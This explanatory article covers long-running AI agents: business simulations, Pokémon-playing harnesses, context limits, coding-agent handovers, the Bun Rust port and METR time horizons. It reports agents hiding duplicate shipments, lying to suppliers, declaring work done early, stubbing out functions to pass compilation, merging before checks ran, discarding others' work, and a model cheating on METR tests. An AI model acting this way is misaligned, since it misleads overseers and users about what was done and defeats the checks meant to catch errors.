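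According to Petersson, Andon Labs came to regard vending machines as too easy and moved on to a shop, radio stations and a café in Stockholm. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran the café first. It agreed to a customer's request for a 99% discount, and the café lost money. GPT-5.5 took over and was much harder to persuade. When the team asked it to justify the opening hours, it studied the sales records and concluded that the hours were ideal because the café had sold nothing outside them, even though the café had never been open at other times. MerchantBench agents eventually receive their feedback, but this agent's schedule prevented it from ever getting evidence about other hours. To get that evidence, it would have had to experiment, for example by opening an hour earlier for a few weeks.

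The most recent test also lets the model choose the business. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), three models each started five real companies, which opened on 30 November 2026 and ran for 77 hours. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each company had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, a browser and email, but no human help. The models had to deliver within 24 hours, offer easy refunds, avoid contacting strangers to sell to them, and provide something customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

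All 15 companies lost money. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales and lost about $203 per company. Its company that printed same-day funeral programmes had two customers and lost $503, the largest loss. Gemini 4 Neon made one sale and lost about $256 per company. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but ranked first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent little on advertising, and a model that spent nothing would have ranked above it.

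Seventy-seven hours is a short time for a new company to find customers, and most human founders would probably also show a loss after three days. The results provide little evidence about whether agents stay coherent over months, but they suggest that finding something people want to buy is harder than running a vending machine when the designers have fixed the demand. The short deadline also distorts the measurement, because money spent on publicity counts as a loss if the test ends before customers arrive.

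### What an end date hides

The year-long simulations have a milder form of the same problem. MerchantBench gives no reward along the way and measures only the expected assets at the final settlement:

J = E[B(T) + D(T) + I(T) + Q(T)]

T is the time when the last order settles, and the four terms are the cash balance, the deposit, funds in transit and money that customers still owe. Vending-Bench 2 counts only the bank balance. Both measures, like any objective with an end time, leave out what happens to the shop afterward.

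A good agent should therefore change its behaviour as the end approaches. In the last days of a Vending-Bench year it should let the machine run empty, because any can left unsold at the end is wasted money. A real shopkeeper who let stock run out every December would lose customers in January. Models do act on such reasoning. After its mistake about day 285, Qwen3.7-Max stopped looking for new products because it thought the end was near. A fixed end also makes it less risky to lie to suppliers. A supplier who discovers a lie on day 360 has only five days left to refuse orders, while in a continuing business that supplier could refuse every later order.

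A year that ends in a reset also doesn't show how the agent would handle what it carried over from that year. Starting a second year with the notes from the first would show whether profits rise or fall. Grok 4.7 would still have its policy of hiding duplicate shipments, and an agent would still hold any false belief like the one that led Claude Opus 4.8 to empty its shop. Five or six trials without a breakdown also can't rule out a kind of breakdown that happens once in several years.

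An agent without an end date must decide for itself how much to invest and for how long, and there are some signs that this is hard. Andon Labs' radio stations, which had no closing date, spent their income almost as soon as it arrived, often on new songs, and Petersson saw little evidence of long-term investment. Outside pressure may also matter. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee in the original simulation, GPT-4o mini didn't sell more and tended to wait repeatedly for the next day. That model was weak by current standards, and it is an open question whether stronger ones drift in the same way when nothing forces them to act.

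Real businesses have no artificial end, but they can't be repeated. GPT-5.5 took over the Stockholm café after newspapers had lost interest in it, so its results aren't comparable with Gemini's. Andon Labs proposes copying a real business at a chosen moment, including everything the agent has accumulated, and continuing it in simulation as often as needed. Petersson reports that agents in such copies are much less likely to suspect a test, especially in the first few turns. The team used the method after a listener persuaded a Gemini model at one of the radio stations to play a song associated with Nazi marches. In 25 repetitions per model, Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. This method lets the team test a single decision after a long real history, but the simulated customers become less realistic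 the longer the copy runs.

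## Playing Pokémon for hundreds of hours with a limited context

A full context window rarely seems to have caused the collapse in the vending simulations. Role-playing games strain the window much more, because a clue from the tenth hour may determine what to do in the two-hundredth. *Pokémon Red* and *Pokémon Blue*, two nearly identical Game Boy games from the 1990s, became the best-known example in 2025. The player explores towns, caves and buildings, trains a team of creatures, wins eight badges and finally has to beat a group of champions. An agent that plays one of these games isn't always-on in the full sense, because the games have an end, but it does play for hundreds of hours without a reset. Several agents did so on the streaming site Twitch, where viewers could see what they remembered and forgot.

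David Hershey of Anthropic developed the Claude stream. Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed about 35,000 actions and 140 hours to win three badges, according to *claude plays pokemon*, an outside analysis of the stream's software. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* reports that an average person finishes the whole game in 26 hours.

Each action brought a new screenshot and data from the game's memory, and Claude often wrote several paragraphs of reasoning before it pressed a button. If each action added 1,000 tokens to the history, the 35,000 actions would come to 35 million tokens, 175 times Claude's 200,000-token context window. Even a million-token window would be full after 1,000 actions.

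### How the harnesses summarised and kept notes

The early Claude harness used a summary and a file of notes. When the conversation passed a set number of turns, the harness prompted Claude to write a detailed summary of recent progress, cleared the conversation and put the summary at the start of the new one. It kept the notes file each time and included all of it in every prompt. Claude could add, change or delete entries on its location, progress, goals and inventory. After each summary, a second model checked the notes for contradictions, outdated entries and gaps.

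Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, built a different harness for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhang's *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025) explains that the harness replaced the messages with a summary about every 100 actions to save tokens. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) adds that it compressed the existing summaries again every 1,000 turns. An ordinary program, not a language model, read the player's position from the game and kept a map of every tile the player had explored, with a count of visits, so this information did not depend on the summaries. Every 25 turns, another copy of Gemini criticised the recent play, and two more copies planned routes and solved puzzles on request.

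Gemini finished *Pokémon Blue* on 2 May 2025 after 813 hours, during which Zhang kept changing the harness. A second run with the finished harness took 406.5 hours, but it also used a newer version of the model and a different prompt, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the harness. Later that year, GPT-5 finished *Pokémon Red* in 6,470 steps, compared with 18,184 for OpenAI's earlier o3, according to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*. These counts can't be compared with Claude's or Gemini's results, because each harness gives its model different information and may count a step differently.

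### False beliefs and repeated actions

Claude kept going in circles even though it took notes. In one run, it spent 78 hours in Mt. Moon, a cave with only a few levels. It often tried to talk to trainers it had already beaten, and it sometimes forgot facts it had written down. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* describes how Claude reappeared at a Pokémon Center near the cave and wrongly believed it had found its way through.

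Gemini's best-known mistake was to spend many hours looking for Tea, an item that doesn't exist in the original game, or trying to give it to a thirsty guard. In the original, the guard lets the player pass in return for a drink from a vending machine. Gemini confused this with later remakes, in which the guard wants Tea.

*Gemini 2.5* uses "context poisoning" to mean false information that has spread to several parts of the context, such as the goals and the summary. For example, the model might conclude that it needs the tea and make this its main goal. The next summary repeats the goal, and the one after that is based on the first. By then, a single failed attempt to find the tea has to outweigh several statements that it exists. The critic was a weak safeguard because it read the same context as the player, and some of Gemini's fixations came from the critic itself. For the second run,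 Zhang told Gemini to play as if it had never seen the game. This prevented several of the old confusions, though it may also have kept Gemini from using what it correctly remembered.

When more of the original history was kept and the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, Gemini tended to repeat past actions instead of making new plans. Google's researchers call this observation anecdotal. They distinguish finding a fact in a long text, which Gemini 2.5 Pro did well, from using a long text to work out what to do next. Frequent summaries keep the context shorter but lose details.

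### How the models of 2026 played

Claude Opus 4.5 got much further than its predecessors but took an enormous number of steps. According to *a year late claude finally beats pokemon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Claude spent about 50,000 steps in one office building because the key it needed was on the floor and it considered items there worthless. A mansion with switches and barriers took another 112,000 steps, partly because Claude kept writing mistakes into its notes. By early 2026, it had all eight badges and was stuck in a cave called Victory Road after 230,000 steps, according to *claude plays pokemon opus 4 5 follow up*.

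The notes also helped at least once. Claude had passed by an item early on, and when it needed the item much later to push boulders, it used its notes to go straight back.

Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps and then stayed there for months. The player has to push boulders onto switches, which the model often mistook for decoration. One commenter on the LessWrong post recalls that the model once wrote a note describing a switch, used it to solve later puzzles, and then deleted it while tidying its files. Opus 4.7 could see the switches clearly and finished the game in May 2026. Changes to its harness also let it save screenshots for later reference and press more buttons in one turn. The post attributes the win to many small improvements, with better vision as the last one needed.

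The notes had improved too. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares two models after 14,000 steps. Sonnet 3.5 had only reached the second town and had 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar-like creatures. Opus 4.6 had earned three badges and had 10 files sorted into folders. Its notes included the exact position of a wall it had confirmed to be solid, which could help it avoid walking into the wall again.

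In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 finished the remake *Pokémon FireRed* using only screenshots, with no map or navigation aids, according to Anthropic's *claude fable 5 mythos 5*. This shows less about memory than it seems to, because models have read walkthroughs of these games. *The Brave Wanderer* reports that Fable 5 wrote down an item's name 141 turns before the game showed it, and sets up a new test on a fan-made Pokémon game from 2026.

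The card game *Slay the Spire* is harder to memorise because its cards and paths change with each attempt. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that the best models now win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. When Anthropic gave models a folder for notes in this game, Fable 5's performance improved three times as much as Opus 4.8's. GPT-6 Astra finished the puzzle game *Portal* in 24 hours, using $571 in tokens (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, September 2026). The best models can now finish long games, but they still depend on summaries and notes because their context is still limited.

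### What each extra token costs

The limit comes from attention, the part of a language model that lets it use earlier tokens when processing each new one. In every layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens. The better a key matches, the more the corresponding value contributes to the result.

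The hundredth token therefore takes about 100 comparisons and the millionth takes about a million. For a text of N tokens, the total is

1 + 2 + … + N = N(N + 1) / 2

or roughly half the square of N. Ten times as much text means 100 times as many comparisons. The rest of the model's work grows only in proportion to the text, so attention dominates the cost only when the text is long.

To avoid recomputing the keys and values of the whole history for every new token, the server stores them. Each layer has several sets of keys and values, called heads. For a model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 numbers per key or value and 2 bytes per number, one token takes up

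2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

where the first 2 stands for one key and one value. That is about 0.33 MB for a token whose text takes up a few bytes. A million tokens need some 330 GB, which is more than four AI chips with 80 GB of memory each can hold, and this is for a single conversation.

The user pays for this at every step. If the earlier agent that adds 1,000 tokens per action never summarises, the model reads a million tokens on the thousandth action and about 500 million over all 1,000 actions. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, that would cost $5,000. Providers give a large discount when they can reuse stored keys and values. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price, which cuts the bill to roughly $500. If the agent instead replaces its history with a short summary every 100 actions, the model reads only about 50 million tokens, which would cost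 about $500 without the discount or $50 with it.

### Why a window that fits everything may still fail

Money and memory chips can solve the cost problem, but accuracy also tends to fall as the input grows. The database company Chroma measured this decline in 2025 and called it context rot. In Chroma's *Lance Martin on the Current State of Agents* (2026), an interview with an agent developer, the speakers recall that the large AI companies didn't acknowledge the effect at first but later did.

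A simplified calculation suggests one reason. The model converts its match scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose that one token contains the answer, and that its score is 10 points higher than the score of each of N irrelevant tokens. Its weight is then

e^10 / (e^10 + N)

The answer gets 69% of the weight with 10,000 irrelevant tokens, but only 2% with a million. This decline isn't inevitable, because real models have many heads and can learn to produce larger gaps between scores. But the gap has to keep widening as the text grows, and a long game contains a lot of text that closely resembles the answer, such as records of forty earlier visits to the same cave.

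Models also tend to continue patterns in the text, so if the last 300 actions consist of walking into a wall, the model is likely to try it again. Gemini had a related failure when its Pokémon were close to defeat. It kept reasoning about the need to heal or escape, and for long stretches it stopped using the route planner, which was still available.

Tests from 2026 show that the problem has shrunk but not disappeared. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens. Its context window holds one million, as Willison notes, and can't have contained all of that text at once, so the result also depends on how well the model summarises and takes notes. The problem also appeared in software tests by Froger and colleagues, where every model did better with summaries than with a long raw history.

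### Compaction and what it loses

Repeated many times, compaction can lose almost everything that happened early on. Suppose a detail has a 0.95 chance of surviving each round. Its chance of surviving 50 rounds is

0.95^50 ≈ 0.08

so out of 100 such details, about eight are left. Half have gone after only 14 rounds.

The number of rounds matters as much as the quality of each summary. Over 10,000 actions, a harness that rewrites its entire summary every 100 actions puts an early detail through 100 rounds, and the detail has a 0.6% chance of surviving them all. Zhang's harness compressed old summaries only every 1,000 turns, so the same detail would go through about 11 rounds and have a 57% chance of surviving, but the context window would have to hold more summaries.

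The calculation assumes that every detail is equally likely to survive each round. In practice, a good model repeats its main goal every time and drops what seems minor. With a survival chance of 0.999 per round, a detail has a 95% chance of lasting 50 rounds. But the model has to drop details before it is clear which ones it will need. Ding and colleagues warn that a summary can lose the exact date or identifier that a later action depends on and still do well on general tests of recall. A summary can also drop one of the user's instructions, which may be far more dangerous than losing the location of a switch.

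Newer models make better use of compaction. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% no matter how many tokens it could use across its summaries. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 84%. The newer models are also better at searching, so only part of the difference comes from their summaries.

### Retrieval, sub-agents and fixed-size memory

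With retrieval, the harness keeps the original text outside the window, and the agent searches for the parts it needs. For bulky tool results, Chroma's interview recommends saving the full result as a file and leaving only a pointer and perhaps a short summary in the context. The stored text doesn't lose detail with each round of compaction. On BrowseComp-Plus, a related search test, giving Sonnet 4.5 a folder of files raised its accuracy from 60.4% to 67.2%.

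A search helps only if the agent knows to look something up. An agent that is sure the guard wants tea has no reason to search for the alternative. The search may also return the wrong thing. Ding and colleagues point out that an old summary can outrank newer evidence because it matches the query better. And an agent can delete a stored note, as Opus 4.6 did with its note about the switch.

Sub-agents keep material out of the main agent's context window by doing part of the work in their own. When Gemini had to cross a maze, it could call the route planner, which often reasoned over more than 100,000 tokens and returned a path of up to 50 moves, or 150 in extreme cases. The main agent had to read only the path. The planner solved one maze on the first attempt, though the main agent had found it difficult to work through step by step.

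How much sub-agents help depends on how well the work can be divided. On BrowseComp, they improved Opus 4.6's results by only 2.8% over its best runs without them. A sub-agent also has only the information that the main agent or the harness passes on. If that includes the false belief about the tea, the sub-agent may plan a good route but still send the main agent to a place that has no tea.

A more radical remedy is to change the model's architecture. Recurrent networks and state-space models keep a fixed-size block of numbers and update it after each token, so the millionth token takes no more computation to process than the hundredth. They don't store a separate key and value for every token, so the size of the block limits how much they can retain. Suppose the block holds 10 MB, or 80 million bits. For a million tokens, that is 80 bits per token, which in principle is enough to store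 the text itself. For 10 billion tokens, it is 0.008 bits per token, so the network has to discard nearly everything as it reads. A summary written by an agent also leaves out most of the detail, but people can't easily read and correct the network's block of numbers as they could a summary.

Hybrid models use full attention in some layers and fixed-size memory in the others. If only 20 of the 80 layers in the earlier example used full attention, a million tokens would need about 82 GB plus a small fixed amount, instead of 330 GB. But the stored data still grows with every token.

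These remedies work best in combination. Zhang's harness used summaries for the story so far, an exact map for the terrain and sub-agents for the mazes. The map was the most reliable because the designer knew in advance what a player would need to remember. In open-ended work, nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to remember.

### Epoch AI's case for much longer contexts

A model with a large enough context window might need far fewer of these remedies. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that very long contexts could allow continual learning, in which a model keeps improving from experience after its release. Models can already learn a method from examples in the prompt without changing their weights. If the window held months of work, a model could draw on its earlier mistakes and corrections in the next job.

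Current windows are far too small for that. Epoch AI assumes that a screen recording takes two images per second at 250 tokens each, so a million tokens last 2,000 seconds, or about half an hour. Text is much more compact. Epoch AI estimates that a person at work reads and thinks the equivalent of about 100,000 tokens a day, or about 35 million a year. The table combines these estimates with the example model above, which uses full attention in every layer.

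| Tokens | Experience they could hold | Stored keys and values | Comparisons, relative to a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | half an hour of screen recording | 0.33 TB | 1 |
| 10 million | about six hours of screen recording | 3.3 TB | 100 |
| 35 million | a year of reading and thinking, as text | 11 TB | about 1,200 |
| 10 billion | eight months of continuous screen recording | 3,300 TB | 100 million |

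The last row shows why Epoch AI says that both hardware and algorithms would have to improve a great deal. Google DeepMind once built a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window but did not release it because it was too expensive to run.

Epoch AI also pointed out that context windows had been growing about 30-fold a year. At that rate, they would go from a million tokens to 10 billion in less than three years. Growth has since been slower, at least in some leading models. Fable 5 had a one-million-token window in June 2026, the same size as Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 2025. But Epoch AI's argument doesn't depend on growth continuing at the full rate, because by its text-only estimate, a year of experience would fit in a window just 35 times the present size.

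It is less certain that a model could learn from such a record. Much of what an experienced worker knows is tacit, and a text summary may leave it out. Epoch AI replies that a larger window reduces the need to summarise, and that a model could store its experience in a trained set of keys and values, which can hold more than words can. A model may also lose track of its task long before its window is full. Training on much longer tasks could help, but each experiment would take weeks or months, which would slow research. Somebody would also have to record the work, including conversations that nobody writes down today, and give the model access to it.

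The Pokémon runs raise a further objection, which is that a complete record preserves mistakes as well as lessons. Epoch AI itself notes that models can dwell on earlier errors in a long conversation until users prefer to start over. A 10-billion-token window would still have contained Gemini's entire search for the tea. Epoch AI suggests that a model could use its idle time to reorganise what it has experienced. That would help in this case only if the process identified the belief about the tea as false, which Gemini's summaries and its critic repeatedly failed to do.

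## Coding agents that work in shifts over several days

Gemini could test its belief about the tea only by continuing to play. A coding agent can often check its notes much faster by running the program. Most of a software project's state is also stored in files outside the model, so a new session can continue unfinished work from an earlier one.

### Handing over between sessions

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* compared a long coding job to a project staffed by engineers working in shifts, who each arrive with no memory of the previous shift. For an agent, each shift is a session that starts with an empty context window. Anthropic found that even Opus 4.5, running in a loop with compaction, could not build a production-quality web app from a short request such as "build a clone of claude.ai".

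The agent tended to attempt the whole app at once and often ran out of context in the middle of a feature. In the next session, it found half-written code with no explanation, guessed what had happened, and spent much of its time getting the app to run again. Later in a project, the agent would start a new session, see that much of the app already worked, and declare the job done. According to a summary of the post, also called *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, agents also often marked features as complete without checking that they worked from start to finish.

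In Anthropic's remedy, the agent's first session has a different job from later ones. The agent writes a project setup script, a progress file, and a list of everything the finished app must do. It also makes the first commit in Git, a version-control program. A commit is a snapshot of the project's files that Git can restore later.

For the copy of claude.ai, the list had more than 200 features, each with steps for checking it. To test the "New Chat" button, for example, the agent clicks it and looks for a new conversation in the sidebar. Every feature starts out marked as failing, so in any session the agent can check whether the project is finished by counting the remaining failures. The list is in JSON, a strict data format, because the models were less likely to overwrite it, according to a talk page from the conference organiser AI Engineer.

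In each later session, the agent reads the progress file and the Git history, then works on a single feature. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, the agent tests the feature in a browser, as a user would, then commits the code and updates the notes. The code has to be clean enough for another developer to start on something new straight away. Suppose the agent breaks the login page in session 40 while adding file uploads. In session 41, it can find the fault by trying to log in, and Git still holds the version in which the login page worked.

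Osmani estimates that a developer can build a working version of the method in an evening with a short script and a JSON file, and that most of what Google and Anthropic add makes the method recoverable, secure and easy to observe.

### A second agent to check the work

By the time Anthropic described a later version of the harness in March 2026, some of the original parts had become unnecessary. Sonnet 4.5 stopped work early when it estimated that it was near its context limit. Compaction did not fix this, so the harness cleared the whole context window and started a fresh agent with a handover file. The early stopping was largely gone in Opus 4.5, so the engineers went back to one continuous session with compaction.

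A more persistent problem was that agents praised their own work, even when a person could see it was mediocre. The new harness therefore separates building from judging. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator clicks through the running app and grades it. Before each block of work, the generator and evaluator agree in writing on what counts as done. One block, a level editor for a video game, had 27 criteria.

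Anthropic gave this harness and a single agent the same request, to build a program for making retro video games. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the game's characters did not respond to input. The full harness cost more than 20 times as much and produced a playable game, though a wall blocked part of one level. This is only one comparison, and the engineer who built the harness also judged the results.

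The evaluator needed several rounds of tuning. In early runs it found real faults, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. With Opus 4.6, the engineer stopped dividing the work into blocks and moved the evaluation to the end. In a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, the evaluator found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. Anthropic concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost when the task is at the edge of what the model can do alone, and otherwise mainly adds expense.

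### Porting Bun in eleven days

A much larger project followed in May 2026. Bun is a program that developers use to run, test and package JavaScript code, and it has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand. Mistakes in doing this kept causing memory leaks and crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, catches many such mistakes before the program runs.

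Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains that rewriting it by hand would have stopped other development for a year, so the team had planned to keep Zig and enforce stricter rules. He then tried a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so his account also advertises his employer's product.

He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each pattern in the old code, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. A second document recorded how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, he set the agents to work on all 1,448. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked in four separate copies of the project. One agent wrote each change, and at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong. The reviewers saw the change but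 none of the reasoning behind it. In one case, they caught code that compiled without errors but freed a piece of memory while another part of the program was still using it.

The first full attempt went wrong within about two minutes. Agents sharing the same files ran Git commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted work, including each other's. Sumner had Claude change the instructions to forbid these commands. Later, when told to get everything to compile, Claude replaced some functions with stubs, placeholders that compile but do nothing, which is much like declaring a project finished too early. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the stubs stopped a few hours later. He generally corrected the process that generated bad code rather than repairing the code by hand.

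Once the code compiled, the failing tests became the to-do list. Two days after the first run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Bun's post reports that Sumner merged the new code on 14 May, after every test had passed on all platforms, with none skipped or deleted. On Linux alone, the tests made almost 1.4 million checks.

The work cost about $165,000, according to the post. The agents wrote 690 million tokens, read 5.9 billion new ones and reread 72 billion that the server had already stored. At Fable 5's launch prices, the rereading alone would cost about $72,000, even with the 90% discount for stored tokens. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

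The new version has worked in practice. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has run on it since June, and Willison confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the program installed on his computer. But the tests had missed some bugs. By July, the team had found and fixed 19 that the port had introduced. In one, an agent had translated a Zig check into a Rust check that looked almost the same. The check contained a step that the program needed, but Rust removes checks of this kind from the version that users receive, so the bug appeared there and never in the developers' test version. Another bug came from a temporary number that an agent had left in the code for a later phase to replace. It cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded.

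### Why the port was a bounded task

The agents worked for 11 days without a break, but they had a fixed goal. The new program had to do what the old one did, so anyone unsure about a detail could check the old code. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains why rewrites usually overrun. Developers estimate nine months, but in the meantime the original program gains features that the new version also needs, and the work may take two years. Here the original had little time to change, because the rewrite took only 11 days.

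Bun's tests also existed before the agents started. They are written in TypeScript, a different language from either version of the program, so the same tests could check both. Tests that an agent writes itself may be less useful. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered*, reports that an agent wrote 154 tests for a website, none of which covered the main thing users do there. The agent also merged changes before the automatic checks had begun, so the rule against merging failed changes did not stop it.

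Git recorded the work in 6,778 commits, so a bad change wasted little more than the time needed to find and undo it. Merging the code did not release it to the public, so Sumner could keep testing it before most users depended on it. He also spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output and adjusting their instructions.

An assistant that manages a mailbox has no older program to imitate, and nobody can write tests for what its owner will want months from now. Version history can't recall an email once it is sent.

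### What METR's time horizon measures

The length of a project is not a direct measure of how difficult it was for the agents. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they take human experts. It pays skilled people to do software tasks, times them, and has an agent try each task several times. It then fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%.

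METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon might need only two hours for a task that takes a person 12. The people are new to the task, like a contractor on the first day, and somebody who already knew the project would probably be faster.

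Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses figures from METR's data file, lists a horizon of about 12.0 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The longest horizon listed is about 17.4 hours, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because only five of its 228 tasks take people that long. Cotra (2026) adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that for long tasks, METR more often had to estimate human completion times instead of measuring them.

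The horizons of later models have been harder to measure. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same harness. R&D World reports that the model's horizon is about 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating count as failures, 71 hours if they are excluded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR does not consider any of these figures a sound measurement. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. The best models of December 2026 may well have horizons far above 12 hours, but 12 hours is the highest listed figure within the reliable range.

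Agents may succeed less often in everyday work than on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with estimates that extend METR's trend to newer models. At a success rate of 80%, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Real work is messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success.

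### The chance of a month without an error

In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of such results in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its chance of success then falls by half over each further stretch of a fixed length, as with a radioactive substance. If that length, the half-life, is h, the chance of getting through a task of length t is

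S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The half-life is the 50% time horizon. If h is 12 hours, an agent completes a 12-hour task half the time and a 24-hour task a quarter of the time. A 30-day month has 720 hours, or 60 half-lives, so on this model the chance that an always-on agent works all month without a failure is 2^(−60), or about 10^(−18). Even with a half-life of 120 hours, ten times as long, the chance would be only 1.6%.

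Ord found that the model fitted METR's early data well, but it fits the newer figures less well. A constant chance of failure implies that the 80% time horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or 3.9 hours for Opus 4.6, but METR's figure is about 70 minutes. All six recent AI models that Metavert lists have shorter 80% horizons than Ord's model predicts. The two horizons aren't fully independent, however, because METR's curve has only two parameters and cannot fit the short and long tasks separately, as METR (2026) acknowledges.

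METR's own curve has the form 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where b sets how steeply success falls. For Opus 4.6, a b of about 0.59 gives both published horizons. The two models then predict very different things about long tasks:

| Task length in human working time | Success with a constant chance of failure | Success on METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 81% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 10% | 33% |
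| 120 hours | 0.1% | 20% |
| 720 hours | about 10^(−18) | 8% |

Both columns are consistent with the same 12-hour horizon, but their figures for a month of work differ by a factor of about 10^17. METR's tasks are far too short to show which figure is closer to the truth, and neither is a forecast.

The gap probably arises in part because tasks that take humans equally long are not equally hard for an agent. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its time horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that lacks a skill would fail at tasks of any length that need it, while an agent with all the necessary skills may have quite a low chance of a slip per hour. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also finds that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI models,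 and that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes.

The human completion times are another source of error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic mistake as large as the usual difference between two people's times would move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. Raising h from 12 to 27.6 hours (12 × 2.3) in Ord's calculation increases the chance of an error-free month to about 1 in 70 million. An error-free month is still very unlikely after that correction, but a different type of curve would overturn this conclusion.

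### What repair changes

Ord's formula treats the first failure as the end, although work can continue if the agent or someone else can repair the error. That assumption suits a test with a single grade, but someone who relies on an agent for years cares more about how much of the time it works properly.

Suppose that an agent is always in one of two conditions, sound or faulty. A sound agent makes errors at a rate of λ per hour, and a faulty one returns to the sound condition at a rate of μ per hour. Let p be the long-run share of time in which the agent is sound. Over a long period, it must become faulty as often as it recovers, so

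pλ = (1 − p)μ

and therefore

p = μ / (λ + μ)

A half-life of 12 hours corresponds to an error rate of λ = ln 2 / 12, or about 0.058 per hour, which means one error per 17.3 hours of sound work. If a repair takes two hours on average, μ is 0.5 per hour, and the agent is sound about 90% of the time (p = 0.5 / 0.558). It still has almost no chance of completing a 720-hour month without an error. In that time, it makes about 37 errors and spends about 75 hours in a faulty condition.

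The speed of repair matters as much as the rate of errors. Halving the repair time to one hour raises p to 95%, and so does doubling the half-life to 24 hours. Slow repair is very costly:

| Average time until an error is repaired | Share of time in a sound condition |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 90% |
| 12 hours | 59% |
| 2 days | 27% |
| 1 week | 9% |

The port of Bun, for example, was comparable to a year's work for three engineers, or about 6,000 hours. That is 500 half-lives of 12 hours, and Ord's formula gives a chance of about 10^(−150) of getting through them without a failure. The agents made thousands of errors, but they succeeded because the compiler, the tests and the reviewers found most of them within minutes or days. METR would not call the port a 6,000-hour task, because agents could translate many of the files in parallel. But dividing the work would not have helped much without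 the checks, since one bad file can stop the whole program from starting.

The calculation rests on several assumptions, and an always-on agent violates most of them. First, it treats the failures METR records as errors that somebody can repair. METR grades a task at the end, so an agent that notices and corrects its own mistake still passes. The 12-hour horizon therefore already includes self-correction, and any further repair must come from something else, such as a test, a second agent or a person. If the agent failed because it lacked a skill, trying again may not help.

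The formula also assumes that every error is eventually found. If one error in 20 escapes every check, the agent makes its first undetected error after about 384 hours, or 16 days, on average. If nobody ever finds that error, the long-run share of sound time is zero, however quickly the other errors are repaired. Some undetected errors are harmless, but a wrong price in an agent's notes can affect every later order.

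Third, the formula measures only time. A two-hour fault may delay a report, or it may lead the agent to delete files or send money, which repairing the agent's notes later won't undo. Also, λ is defined per hour of human work, not per clock hour. If an agent works six times as fast as a person, it makes an error every three hours or so of running time. If each repair takes two hours of running time, the agent is sound only 59% of the time. An agent that sleeps most of the day makes fewer errors per day, but an error may also go undiscovered for much longer, until the next run.

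### When an agent sees its own mistakes

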